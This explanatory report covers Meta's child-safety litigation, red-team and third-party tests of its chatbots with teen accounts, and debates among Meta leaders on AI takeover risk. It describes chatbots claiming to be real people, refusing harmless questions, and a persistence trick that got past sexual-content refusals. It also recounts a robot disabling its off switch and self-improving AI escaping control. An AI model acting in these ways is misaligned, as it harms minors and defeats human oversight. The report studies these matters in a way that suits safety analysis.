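Most of the findings in Biedscheid's August order concern notifications, endless feeds, recommendations, and their effects on teenagers' mental health and safety, but one is about AI. He found that the harm extends to users interacting with Meta's chatbots in a sexualised way. He relied on Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, who testified in May about how adults and adolescents can misuse the chatbots and why this is dangerous for minors. He cited none of the messages from 2024 in that finding, so he did not rule there on who at Meta was to blame.

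Torrez said the order also includes "a direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors". The order is the only one of the three outcomes that directly limits the conduct the guidelines allowed. But it binds Meta only in New Mexico, and PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) noted that the company has no deadline for introducing the measures.

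Biedscheid repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment as limits on what his state court could order, according to News From The States. He also found that Meta shares responsibility with companies such as Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and that its platforms are valuable to many New Mexicans. He wanted to reduce the nuisance without making the platforms uncompetitive.

Ortutay and Yu (2026) reported in *Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory* that $420 million of the $567 million would pay for treatment for young people. The rest would go to prevention, screening and other costs over five years. The jury's penalty brings the total Meta owes New Mexico to $942 million, less than 2 percent of the company's 2025 profit of about $60 billion. Restrictions on the product may well matter more to Meta than the money. In April, Meta had threatened to withdraw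 its apps from New Mexico.

Meta said it would appeal both the verdict and the August order, and would keep defending itself "against claims that misrepresent the facts." A higher court could still reduce the payments or remove the restrictions on chatbots. Meta disputes how the state has used the internal messages, but not that its staff wrote them.

### The settlement with the other states

On 18 August 2026 Meta went on trial again, this time in a federal court in Oakland, California. The states of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were seeking roughly $200 billion in penalties on the first of many similar claims. Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) put the payments at up to $17.1 billion, with Texas settling separately for more than $1 billion.

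*Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) explains that Meta will hold back about $5.3 billion of the settlement unless Google and TikTok make similar changes and contribute similar sums. If they refuse, Meta will pay under $13 billion in total. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, has approved the agreement.

The states had accused Meta of misleading people about risks, using features that induce compulsive use, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. None of these accusations was about chatbots. The remedies match the accusations: a two-hour daily limit for teenagers across Facebook and Instagram, a block on access between midnight and 6 a.m., no notifications during school hours, and better age checks. Teenagers who spend less time on Instagram may also spend less time with its chatbots as a side effect.

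Because the agreement was a settlement, it also left the states' accusations undecided. Discovery still mattered to the result. EPIC, a privacy organisation, observed that the states had relied heavily on Meta's internal research and messages to argue that the company understood the risks to minors. After the verdict in Santa Fe, Meta had reason to fear how a jury would respond to such documents.

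In May 2025, three months before Reuters published the guidelines, attorneys general from 28 states joined a letter about Meta's chatbots, according to *Attorney General Marshall Demands Meta Halt AI Role Playing Feature* (2025), from the Alabama Attorney General's Office. Kentucky signed the letter and was also one of the four states at trial in Oakland. Several states evidently treated the chatbots as a separate problem from the one they had sued over.

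*Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Torrez called the national deal "real progress" but regretted that it did not match New Mexico's ban on romantic and sexualised chats with minors. By then Torrez was drafting a state law to extend child safety protections to AI chatbots.

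## What tests of Meta's chatbots with minors found

Journalists, charities, academics and Meta's own staff have tested how Meta's chatbots behave with users who seem to be teenagers, but they tested different products and defined failure differently.

### The Wall Street Journal's test accounts

Wall Street Journal reporters began testing Meta's chatbots in January 2025, after hearing that the company's staff were worried about them, and held hundreds of conversations over several months. They tested both the Meta AI assistant and characters that users had made, to see whether the chatbots would take part in sexual role-play when the user was a minor or the chatbot was playing one. The resulting article, *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users—Even Children* (2025), gives examples but no failure rate.

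Both kinds of chatbot did so. The assistant took part with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the tester began by giving an age and school grade, and it routinely worked the user's age into the story. At first it often refused or suggested something innocent, such as building a snowman. The reporters could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene, a request any curious 13-year-old might think of.

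Teenagers could not easily reach the user-made characters by then. For 404 Media's *Instagram is blocking minors from accessing chatbot platform AI Studio*, reporters tried to open AI Studio, Meta's site for making and finding characters, from several accounts with under-18 birthdates and got an error page each time. The assistant was therefore the main danger to teenagers who had registered with their real age. The larger problem with the user-made characters was that adults could role-play with personas of children.

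A Meta spokesman told the Journal that the newspaper's use of the product was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical." In Axios' *Mixed messages on AI for teens* (2025), Andy Stone, another Meta spokesman, estimated that sexual content had made up less than 0.02 percent of what Meta AI and the user-made characters sent to people under 18 over 30 days.

### The red-team report of 6 June 2025

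On 16 February 2026 Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and expert witness for New Mexico, showed the jury an internal Meta red-team report dated 6 June 2025. Meta had tested a chatbot product with prompts designed to draw out replies that broke its content policies, and counted each such reply as a failure. The product failed on 66.8 percent of the prompts about child sexual exploitation, 63.6 percent of those about sex-related crime, violence and hate, and 54.8 percent of those about suicide and self-harm.

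McCoy testified that, given how severe some of these conversations were, this was "not something that I would want an under-18 user to be exposed to". Meta says that it never launched the product, and that these results were the reason.

Some early coverage missed that the tests were of an unreleased product. Axios first published its story as *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots* and described the results as those of Meta's chatbots in general. It later changed the headline to *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). McCoy's university kept the original headline on its notice, *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, which still attributes failure rates of up to 67 percent to "its AI chatbots". A reader who finds only that notice could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the chatbots on Instagram failed at those rates.

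### What 66.8 percent measures

Even for the unreleased product, 66.8 percent is a share of deliberately hostile prompts. It doesn't mean that two in three conversations with a teenager would have gone wrong. Suppose a chatbot fails on 66.8 percent of hostile prompts and never fails otherwise, and that one ordinary conversation in 10,000 contains a hostile prompt. These numbers, apart from the 66.8 percent, are invented:

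| | Red-team test | A month of ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Conversations with a hostile prompt | 1,000 | 100 |
| Failures | 668 | 67 |
| Failure rate | 66.8% | 0.0067% |

The chatbot is the same in both columns, but one rate is about 10,000 times the other. The everyday rate is roughly the share of conversations in which someone asks for forbidden content, multiplied by the chance that the chatbot supplies it, plus the rate of failures that nobody asked for. The Journal found some of these unrequested failures, in which user-made characters steered ordinary conversations towards romance.

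Stone's 0.02 percent is therefore compatible with a chatbot that produces sexual content for most people who press for it. The figure is also less reassuring than it sounds because it is a share of responses, not of teenagers. If a million teenagers each received 100 responses in a month, 0.02 percent would be 20,000 sexual responses. Those could all have gone to a few hundred teenagers in long role-plays, or to many thousands who each saw one. Meta also did the counting when its guidelines classed romantic replies to children as acceptable, so it may have left out many responses that parents would have counted.

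The same doubt applies to the red-team report. If the testers passed replies that the guidelines allowed, the true failure rate would be higher than the reported one. But red-teamers are supposed to look for weak spots, and a team that concentrates on the prompts most likely to cause failures will get a high rate from almost any chatbot. Comparing the figure with another company's therefore makes little sense unless both used the same prompts.

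The everyday rate is the better guide to what a typical teenager will see. The attack rate better reflects what happens when a teenager seeks out a sexual conversation, or is lonely and drifts into one. It is also the relevant rate for much more dangerous capabilities, because a person who wants help with a weapon will keep asking and may need only one useful answer.

### Common Sense Media's assessment

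Common Sense Media, the advocacy group whose survey Markey had cited, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford University's Brainstorm Lab. Their testers used accounts with teenagers' ages on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the Meta AI app. Torney (2025) testified that the group's method covers self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, dangerous advice and mental health crises. Common Sense Media (2025) published the results on 28 August, two weeks after the Reuters stories, and recommended that nobody under 18 use Meta AI.

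By then Meta had made changes after the Journal's investigation, including a separate version of the assistant for teenagers. The full assessment, Common Sense Media's *Meta AI*, found the system "much better" than before at filtering sexual content for teenage accounts. The system still didn't always block explicit role-play, and it missed a description of a teacher grooming a pupil, which contained none of the explicit words that usually trigger a filter.

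The results were worse on other subjects. When a tester disclosed active self-harm, the chatbot offered no crisis resources. A companion gave weight-loss advice to a user who claimed to be down to 81 pounds (37 kilograms), and the software stored such details and brought them up in later chats. Companions also claimed to be real people, as Big sis Billie had done with Wongbandue.

The assessment reads partly as a campaign document, and the group launched it alongside a petition against Meta's companions. It gives examples but not the number of conversations that went well, and some examples are minor, such as a recommendation for a brand of deodorant. AI Incident Database's *Meta AI on Instagram Reportedly Facilitated Suicide and Eating Disorder Roleplay* notes that the evidence comes from structured testing rather than confirmed harm to an identified user.

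But the self-harm result is hard to dismiss as a product of the test's design, because the tester used no trick and made no forbidden request. A teenager in trouble would say much the same thing, so a chatbot that misses it is failing in ordinary use.

The assessment also criticised Meta AI for refusing harmless questions about friendship and growing up. A chatbot that refused nearly everything could score very well on hostile prompts but would not help a teenager in distress. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a Microsoft Research study, criticises child-safety evaluations for looking mostly for hostile prompts and obviously harmful text, and for assuming without checking that a refusal is the right answer. The clinicians Meta consulted in 2026 had a similar concern. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), their feedback led the company to work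 on acknowledging teenagers' feelings and not ending conversations with those in distress too abruptly.

### Tests after the October 2025 protections

In November 2025 the same two organisations compared Meta AI with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Testers had sent the chatbots thousands of queries from teenage accounts. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) acknowledged that the chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but rated all four an unacceptable risk for mental health support. Harrison Dupré reported in *Fundamentally Unsafe* that performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations, which are closer to how teenagers use the products.

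Meta did much worse in a test about violence. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN set up accounts as 13-year-old boys and tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios, including school shootings and political assassinations. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, they ran the tests in November and December 2025. Meta had announced its protections for teenagers that October. The simulated boy showed signs of distress, asked about past attacks, and then about targets and weapons. A chatbot failed if it gave "actionable assistance".

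On average the chatbots helped about 75 percent of the time. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gave Meta AI's rate as 97 percent, second only to Perplexity's 100. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* put the total at more than 700 responses. If the testers divided them evenly, each chatbot gave about 70, and Meta AI declined to help in only about two. Much of what it provided may have been easy to find with a search engine, but it is more troubling that it kept answering after a distressed child had made his purpose fairly plain. Anthropic's Claude discouraged the user in 76 percent of its responses, which suggests that a chatbot could have recognized that purpose. Meta told CNN that it had since put in a fix, according to The Verge Today's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence* (2026), but did not specify what it was.

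Meta's best result came a year later, in *SAFE-Teen* (2026), for which Mock, Chen and colleagues ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 models. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about subjects such as self-harm, medication and dependence on the chatbot. One language model played the teenager, and another graded the replies against 22 safety criteria. The researchers ran every scenario twice, the second time with standing instructions that the tested model's user was aged 13 to 17 and that it should avoid romantic role-play.

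With those instructions, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the lowest failure rate, 7.5 percent, compared with 24.9 percent across all 18 models. The standard was strict, since a model failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario. The instructions cut failures on romantic and sexual boundaries from 26 percent to 5 percent across all the models. They helped much less with subtler problems, and the models still failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk 52 percent of the time.

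However, Mock and colleagues tested Muse Spark through a developer interface, with the model set to reason at length before replying. They gave it instructions based on OpenAI's published principles for teenage users. Meta's apps have their own instructions, filters and settings, so a teenager on Instagram might get better or worse replies than the study found. The result does show that Meta can now build a model that behaves fairly well when told it is talking to a teenager.

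The study also casts some doubt on the claim that the Journal's method was unrealistic, since persistence is an ordinary thing for a teenager to try and still works on many models. The clinicians chose which of the teenager's reactions to vary in each scenario. In some versions the teenager accepted a limit, and in others they reworded the request or pressed harder. Without the added instructions, pressing harder raised the failure rate on mental health diagnosis by about 12 percentage points.

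### Whether Meta acted on its tests

The Journal quoted an internal note in which a Meta employee warned of "multiple red-teaming examples" where the AI broke its rules within a few prompts, even after the tester claimed to be 13. Teenagers could already use that chatbot. Meta introduced a separate version for them only after the Journal brought it the same finding, and even that version would role-play up to a kiss.

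An earlier test was a 2023 competition to make chatbots misbehave, held at the hacker conference Defcon. Meta's chatbots were far harder to provoke than its rivals' and also more boring. People familiar with the episode told the Journal that Zuckerberg was upset that the team was playing it too safe, and that Meta then loosened its limits, including those on romantic role-play.

The June 2025 report is the best evidence in Meta's favor, although New Mexico introduced it as evidence against the company. If bad results did stop the launch, the red team found the problem and managers acted on it. The public has only Meta's account of why the launch was stopped, and companies drop products for many reasons, but a two-thirds failure rate on child sexual exploitation would be a good reason to drop one.

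Meta had the means to test chatbots. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI* relayed a WIRED report that Meta sent more than 45,000 prompts to rival chatbots in a single round in August 2025, many of them written as if by children in crisis. Meta called this standard safety testing. The same month, Common Sense Media reported that Meta's own assistant had missed a plain disclosure of self-harm.

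The tests show that Meta's safety process worked in one case and failed in another, though its staff found the faults both times. By Meta's account, they were able to stop a product that had no users yet, but the assistant stayed open to 13-year-olds until reporters contacted the company. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, especially as outsiders seldom hear about products a company abandons. But the assistant was the harder test of Meta's willingness to act, because withholding an unreleased product is usually easier than restricting one that people already use and the chief executive wants to grow.

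## What Meta's leaders have said about existential risk

Yann LeCun is the main reason people connect Galactica and Meta's chatbots with existential risk. As Meta's chief AI scientist, he spent years dismissing the fear of an AI takeover. In June 2023 he told a press event in Paris that the idea of AI as a grave threat to humanity was "preposterously ridiculous", according to Chloe Taylor's *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023). When the Wall Street Journal asked him in October 2024 whether AI would become smart enough to threaten people, he replied, "That's complete B.S.", as TechSpot reported.

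Meta's leaders have made at least three different claims about existential risk from AI: that it is unreal, that it is distant, and that it is real but best addressed by making AI available to everyone. Someone who believes the risk is unreal has no reason to prepare for it. Someone who thinks it is distant might fund research now and delay restrictions, and someone who wants to spread AI widely has to explain why that would make a dangerous technology safer.

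### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun's central argument is that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote in Scientific American that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do." In LeCun's view, people want to dominate one another because they belong to a social species with hierarchies, like baboons and chimpanzees. Orangutans are also intelligent, but they live mostly alone and have no interest in dominating others. LeCun told The Hub, a Canadian news site, in June 2023 that even among humans the smartest are not generally the ones who want to lead. He argues that a machine would have whatever drives its builders gave it, and that they would build it to be subservient.

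This answers the film scenario in which a computer becomes intelligent and then seeks power. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was worried instead about instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to require the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on. He and LeCun argued about it on Facebook in 2019, in an exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

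Russell's example was a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point, and a person will, with probability p, switch the robot off before it fetches the coffee. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − p points. If it first presses a button that disables the person, its expected reward is the full point. Pressing the button is the better plan for any p above zero, although nobody gave the robot a desire for power or survival.

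LeCun accepted the logic but thought it irrelevant, because someone would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. He wrote that cars without brakes would kill people too, but asked why anyone would leave out the brakes. He is right about the coffee example, because if the robot loses c points for disabling the person, it will leave the person alone whenever c is larger than p.

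But a penalty covers only the misbehaviour its designers thought of. Zador, who was on LeCun's side, pointed out that an all-powerful robot needn't kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. LeCun said engineers could deal with such problems as they appeared by adding terms to the machine's objective, much as societies pass new laws. He expected this to be far easier with machines than with people, because engineers can change a machine's goals directly.

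LeCun gave Facebook as an example of correcting an objective. He wrote that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought the example supported his own argument. He said Facebook's platform was not especially intelligent but was extremely powerful because it reached billions of people, and added, "And yet they put the wrong objective function into it." Meta could revise a bad objective, as LeCun said, but its very capable engineers had first built one and run it on a large part of the world's population.

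Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest honour, the 2018 Turing Award, with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, summed up the argument while it was under way. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was unwilling to risk everyone's lives on the remaining 0.1 percent. This partly explains how LeCun could find the worry absurd without denying that a machine might be badly designed.

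If the safeguards failed, LeCun proposed building a second AI to stop the first. He expected a machine specialised in neutralising a rogue one to win if both had similar computing power. He compared such machines to police with authority over AI systems but not over people. This worried Bengio, who explained why with an example from his own field. In some forms of training, one model learns to produce outputs that a second model scores highly, and the second model's scoring tends to be biased. If the second model stays fixed, the first settles on a narrow kind of output that scores well. A supervising AI could also have faults, and the system it supervises might find them.

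### Whether language models lead anywhere

LeCun also thought people were wrong to fear that language models would take over. The models lacked persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world, he told the Journal in 2024. He said they were less intelligent than a house cat, and that people overrated them because we usually assume anyone who talks well is clever. If he was right, no amount of scaling up a chatbot would produce a system able to take over, and any system that could would need a design nobody had invented.

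This claim is about how machines will become smarter than people. In Paris, LeCun conceded that there was "no question" they eventually would, though not for many years.

Bengio agreed in 2023 that language models lacked something, describing them as impulsive because they answered without the deliberation people go through before acting. But many researchers were working on the missing part, and he told The Hub it might take them a few years or decades. He had changed his mind because the recent progress had needed no new science, only more data and computing power. He would have worried even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, since governments had taken decades to do "not much" about climate change.

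In his own interview with the site, LeCun predicted that within five years, language models that write one piece at a time would disappear, replaced by systems that could reason and plan and were easier to control. The deadline is June 2028, and the prediction looks poor so far. The leading systems of late 2026, including Meta's, are still language models. In November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, guided its model Claude to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, widely considered the hardest open problem in mathematics. That is hard to describe as manipulating language without reasoning. The result has less bearing on LeCun's point about the physical world, since mathematics doesn't require handling objects.

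LeCun wanted language models abandoned because he considered them "intrinsically unsafe", and he said this would hold even if he was wrong and they did reach human-level intelligence. He wasn't worried, because he expected them to fall short and had a safer design in mind, though he had not built it and did not know whether it would work. His optimism therefore did not extend to every AI that Meta might build. From mid-2025, Meta spent billions of dollars pursuing superintelligence with language models, an approach LeCun had said would produce an unsafe system if it succeeded.

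### Turbojets

When asked how anyone could make superhuman AI safe, LeCun often compared it to aircraft. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had built one, but engineers later made jets so reliable that people fly without worrying. He expected AI to follow the same course, with superhuman AI arriving gradually rather than all at once. Engineers would first build systems much less intelligent than people, run them in closed test environments where they could switch them off, and make them smarter in stages.

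He also thought that buyers would enforce safety, because people don't want dangerous machines. He recalled that engineers in the 1950s seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets but gave them up as too dangerous. He rejected the assumption that more capable AI is more dangerous. Fast Company Middle East reported that he compared current language models to a car that goes three miles an hour and crashes often. A faster car is scarier, he argued, but it can be safer overall if it has brakes, airbags and a system that detects obstacles.

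Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew a different lesson from the history of dangerous products. He told The Hub that drug companies had also once asked the public to trust them, and that after a series of scandals governments made them prove to a regulator that a medicine was safe before selling it. Researchers had long advised against connecting powerful AI to the internet or teaching it to write code, but companies under commercial pressure had already done both.

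The aircraft comparison has another weakness, which LeCun himself touched on in 2019 when he noted that early jetliners lost their wings. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied the wreckage and manufacturers built better planes. This works well when accidents are limited, and the disagreement is over whether the first serious failure of a superhuman system would be limited. If early failures are small, LeCun's method of building and correcting is probably the best one available, but it is a bad method for a system that can prevent people from correcting it.

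LeCun said in Paris, "And if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". This assumes that whoever notices the danger can stop the project, and that no rival will carry on with it. Bengio had doubted this in 2019, when he asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would act stupidly or greedily.

LeCun defended these views in Toronto on 22 June 2023, at a Munk Debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. He and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against Bengio and Tegmark. Karl von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, summarised the positions in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). By his account, LeCun thought AI was about as likely as an asteroid to wipe out humanity, Tegmark put the risk above 10 percent, and Mitchell thought it negligible because she expected AI to remain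 less capable than people for a long time.

The share of the audience who thought that AI posed an existential threat fell from 67 percent before the debate to 64 percent after it, which made LeCun and Mitchell the winners under the rules. But the voting system broke down and the organisers collected the second vote by email, so the small shift may reflect who replied. Although 92 percent of the audience had said they were open to changing their minds, few seem to have done so.

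### Openness against concentration

LeCun's case for open development also depends on how people will use AI. He acknowledged that some will use it to do harm, as some have with every technology. But he argued that well-intentioned people are more numerous and better funded, so they will have more powerful AI. He gave the example of social media companies, which rely heavily on AI to find and remove terrorist propaganda. He opposed rules that would keep research "under lock and key".

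Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI, thought this foolish. When LeCun asked that November whether open source could have stopped Skynet, the murderous computer network in the Terminator films, Hinton replied, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too", according to Benzinga. He also thought people were more likely to exploit the technology if its code was freely available, Tech Monitor reported.

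The joke works only if AI resembles a weapon with no good defence. Open publication helps defenders of ordinary software, because many people look for faults and anyone can install the repair. It helps much less where an attacker needs to succeed only once and a defender has to protect everybody, which is the usual fear about engineered diseases. LeCun's argument that good people outnumber bad ones is therefore strong for ordinary software but weak for engineered diseases. Mitchell, his debating partner, called malicious users the only plausible route to catastrophe, though she trusted society's many layers of protection to prevent it.

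The critics also worry about concentrated power. Bengio argued in 2019 that no person, company or AI should have too much of it. In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, written after many debates with LeCun, he rejected the argument that publishing human-level AI openly would solve the problem. Both men still worried about unaccountable power, but they disagreed about whether releasing the technology openly reduces it.

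### Clegg and Zuckerberg before 2026

Nick Clegg, another of Meta's leaders, defended the release of Llama 2 in July 2023 by telling BBC radio that many of the existential warnings "relate to models that don't currently exist". DailyAI quoted him as adding that the models Meta was publishing fell far short of that and were "in many ways" quite stupid. He placed the danger in the future and didn't say whether it would arrive. His argument was a sound defence of releasing Llama 2, but it didn't justify a policy of publishing every later model, because later models would be more capable.

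Mark Zuckerberg's views were at first closer to LeCun's. In a live Facebook video in July 2017, after a viewer asked about Elon Musk's warnings, he called people who drum up doomsday scenarios negative and "pretty irresponsible".

Eight years later Zuckerberg sounded more careful. In a July 2025 letter on personal superintelligence, he wrote that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Fortune (2025) noted that he also warned that AI could become a force for replacing large parts of society. He still wanted to share the benefits as broadly as possible, but he had stopped treating the worry as irresponsible and accepted that some models might be too risky to publish.

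### LeCun leaves

LeCun announced his departure in November 2025 and became executive chairman of a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. Two months later he criticised Wang and Meta's bet on language models, but did not accuse the company of carelessness. Semafor considered his view of language models close to a consensus by then, but thought he was wrong that it mattered, because every large technology company needed good language models whether or not they led to superintelligence.

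The quarrel is evidence that LeCun was sincere. After the Munk Debate, von Wendt had wondered whether LeCun really believed in his optimism or expressed it because of his job. But LeCun kept insisting that Meta's most expensive project would fail, which an employee who said only what suited the company would not do. This is most directly evidence that he meant what he said about language models, but that opinion was a large part of the reason for his optimism.

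### Balance of power

Zuckerberg set out his own theory of AI safety after LeCun left, first in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July 2026 and then at greater length in an essay dated 10 August. He wrote that superintelligence would probably bring greater challenges than anything in living memory, and added, "We should take this very seriously." He was also surprised that so much of what AI developers say is "filled with doom", and could not understand why anyone who expected AI to make most people irrelevant would rush to build it.

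This is a fair question to ask his competitors. Zuckerberg argued in his essay that once AI can improve itself, any laboratory that doesn't let it do so will fall behind. A developer who fears AI can answer with much the same reason for continuing to build it.

He argued that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people disagree about values and it would have to favour some people's over others'. He proposed giving everyone their own superintelligence instead of trying to perfect one. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. Likewise, one person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills, they could fix the world's software. He thought the most dangerous course would be for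 laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

新智元's *小扎炮轰AI末日论！超级智能要人人可用，少数人控制才危险* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the newspaper article, pointed out that Zuckerberg wanted everyone to be able to use superintelligence but had not promised to publish every capability. Meta could meet that goal without releasing open weights, by offering a free assistant that runs on its own computers. Meta would then control a system that billions of people depend on, which is in tension with his warning about concentrated power. Zuckerberg partly addressed this by promising a mode in which Meta could not see users' information, and by giving the company's independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria for releases.

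Zuckerberg also considered AI that nobody controls. He reasoned that people won't trust an agent with their private affairs unless it serves their interests. He concluded that if billions of people come to use such agents, developers must have solved alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals people want it to. But people also adopt products for other reasons. Meta's assistant had more than a billion monthly users by mid-2025, even though the Wall Street Journal had reported in April that the assistant took part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. People would scrutinise an agent that manages their finances more closely than a chatbot, but they could still judge it only by the behaviour they saw.

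Self-improvement is the hardest case for the theory. Zuckerberg imagined an AI that found ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. He acknowledged that it could become more powerful than everyone else combined while running on only a fraction of the world's computers. He hoped that several laboratories would reach this stage at about the same time, and wanted them to commit a large majority of their computing power to serving people.

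Devoting most computers to people would not guarantee them most of the intelligence. If laboratories devoted 90 of every 100 computers to people and let self-improving AI use the other 10, and that AI became 100 times as efficient, its 10 computers would do the work of 1,000. People would still have 90 percent of the hardware but only about 8 percent of the intelligence. Zuckerberg would presumably reply that the improvements spread, since he wrote that rivals in AI copy innovations within months. His balance would then hold only if rivals copied faster than the leading system improved.

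Some commentators thought Zuckerberg had not faced the evidence. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) observed that he compared AI to earlier inventions at a time when AI systems were breaking out of test environments and designing new viruses. The technology newsletter Platformer called the essay "facile, self-serving". The essay does serve Meta, whose business is distributing things to billions of people. That is a reason to check its argument, but it doesn't prove the argument wrong. The part about self-improvement is less facile than the rest, because Zuckerberg described quite clearly how his own theory fails before proposing a remedy.

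### Wang's warning

On 22 November 2026, after news of the Riemann proof, Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or over an AI a thousand times smarter than people in every field. He criticised his own industry for treating this future as inevitable, which he called lazy thinking, and said people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

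Giella (2026) collected the reactions in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona asked how many more scientists at AI companies would have to warn the public before Congress regulated those companies. Wang told another commentator that he was proud of what he and Zuckerberg had done on safety, and cited Zuckerberg's call to spend most computing power on people.

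Wang warned about self-improvement without constraints, and Zuckerberg had proposed some constraints, so Wang did not explicitly contradict his employer. But Zuckerberg had also written that letting an AI direct its own goals is "not inherently harmful by itself" as long as people keep the balance of power, and Wang sounded much less confident that they could. LeCun had mocked the idea of losing control, while Wang, now in charge of Meta's AI, considered it the likely result of the industry's course.

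| When | Who | Position on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Zuckerberg | Close to unreal: talk of doomsday is irresponsible |
| 2019–2024 | LeCun | Unreal, because engineers will build in safeguards; superhuman AI is also years away; the well-intentioned will have better AI than the malicious |
| July 2023 | Clegg | Distant: the warnings concern models that do not exist |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg | Real enough to limit what Meta publishes |
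| August 2026 | Zuckerberg | Real, and best met by wide distribution |
| November 2026 | Wang | Real and near, but avoidable if the industry changes course |

People merge the claims because LeCun made all of them in some form, as his row shows. The claims support one another loosely, and a listener who rejects one may feel that LeCun has retreated to the next. But someone can believe that language models are a dead end and still fear whatever replaces them, and Zuckerberg's argument for distribution doesn't depend on LeCun's views about dominance.

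### From opinions to conduct

The chatbot guidelines came from Meta's product side, and none of this makes LeCun responsible for them. Nothing published so far shows that he approved the launch of the Galactica demo.

Of the three episodes, his beliefs probably did affect the one involving LLaMA. GZERO Media reported that in early 2023, when Meta felt left behind by ChatGPT, he proposed making the model open source. But the belief that mattered most may have been his enthusiasm for open research, which many scientists who do worry about catastrophe share. The company's frustration at being overlooked also seems to have contributed to the proposal.

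People who doubt that AI will take over can also care about what it does to people now. Mitchell dismissed existential risk more completely than LeCun did, partly because she thought it draws attention away from disinformation and bias. A company run by people who thought like Mitchell might have written very strict rules for chatbots. Similarly, Wang's warning doesn't prove that Meta has become careful, because a person can sincerely fear a technology and keep building it as fast as the competition requires.

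Meta's conduct bears on whether LeCun's argument is correct. His confidence rested largely on a prediction that developers would build in safeguards, notice when something was unsafe, and stop. Meta's withdrawal of the Galactica demo is a small example of a developer stopping. The chatbot guidelines count against his prediction, since Meta's reviewers approved plainly unacceptable rules and Meta removed the passages on romance with children only after a reporter asked about them. Neither case involved a machine that could resist being switched off, so they test only his prediction about how developers behave.

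If any leader's philosophy shaped the chatbots, it was more likely Zuckerberg's. He controls the company, and according to the New Mexico filings he wanted Meta to explain its approach to companion chatbots through "choice and non-censorship". In the 2026 essay he objected to AI that enforces "a centralized set of values" and wanted restrictions on individuals only when "truly required". The resemblance doesn't prove that one idea produced both. Letting users decide has much to recommend it for adults but gives little guidance about a 13-year-old, and his own safety staff were asking him for that guidance in 2024.

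## What Meta's safety frameworks and model reports show

Galactica's developers had measured how often it invented references, but no rule required anyone to act on the results. Since February 2025, Meta has had such rules for its most advanced models, though they cover only catastrophic risks. They specify in advance which test results should prevent Meta from releasing a model until it is safer.

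Meta promised to write safety frameworks when it signed voluntary safety commitments in May 2024. The first was the *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025). The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced it on 7 April 2026, the day before Meta released Muse Spark.

### From an imagined catastrophe to a decision

Under both versions, Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome, such as people with modest skills acquiring a known biological or chemical weapon. It then describes threat scenarios, or chains of events that could lead to that outcome, and lists the abilities a model would need to contribute to them. Staff test the model for those abilities. If it has them, they run harder and more realistic tests, and Meta assigns the model to one of three risk thresholds.

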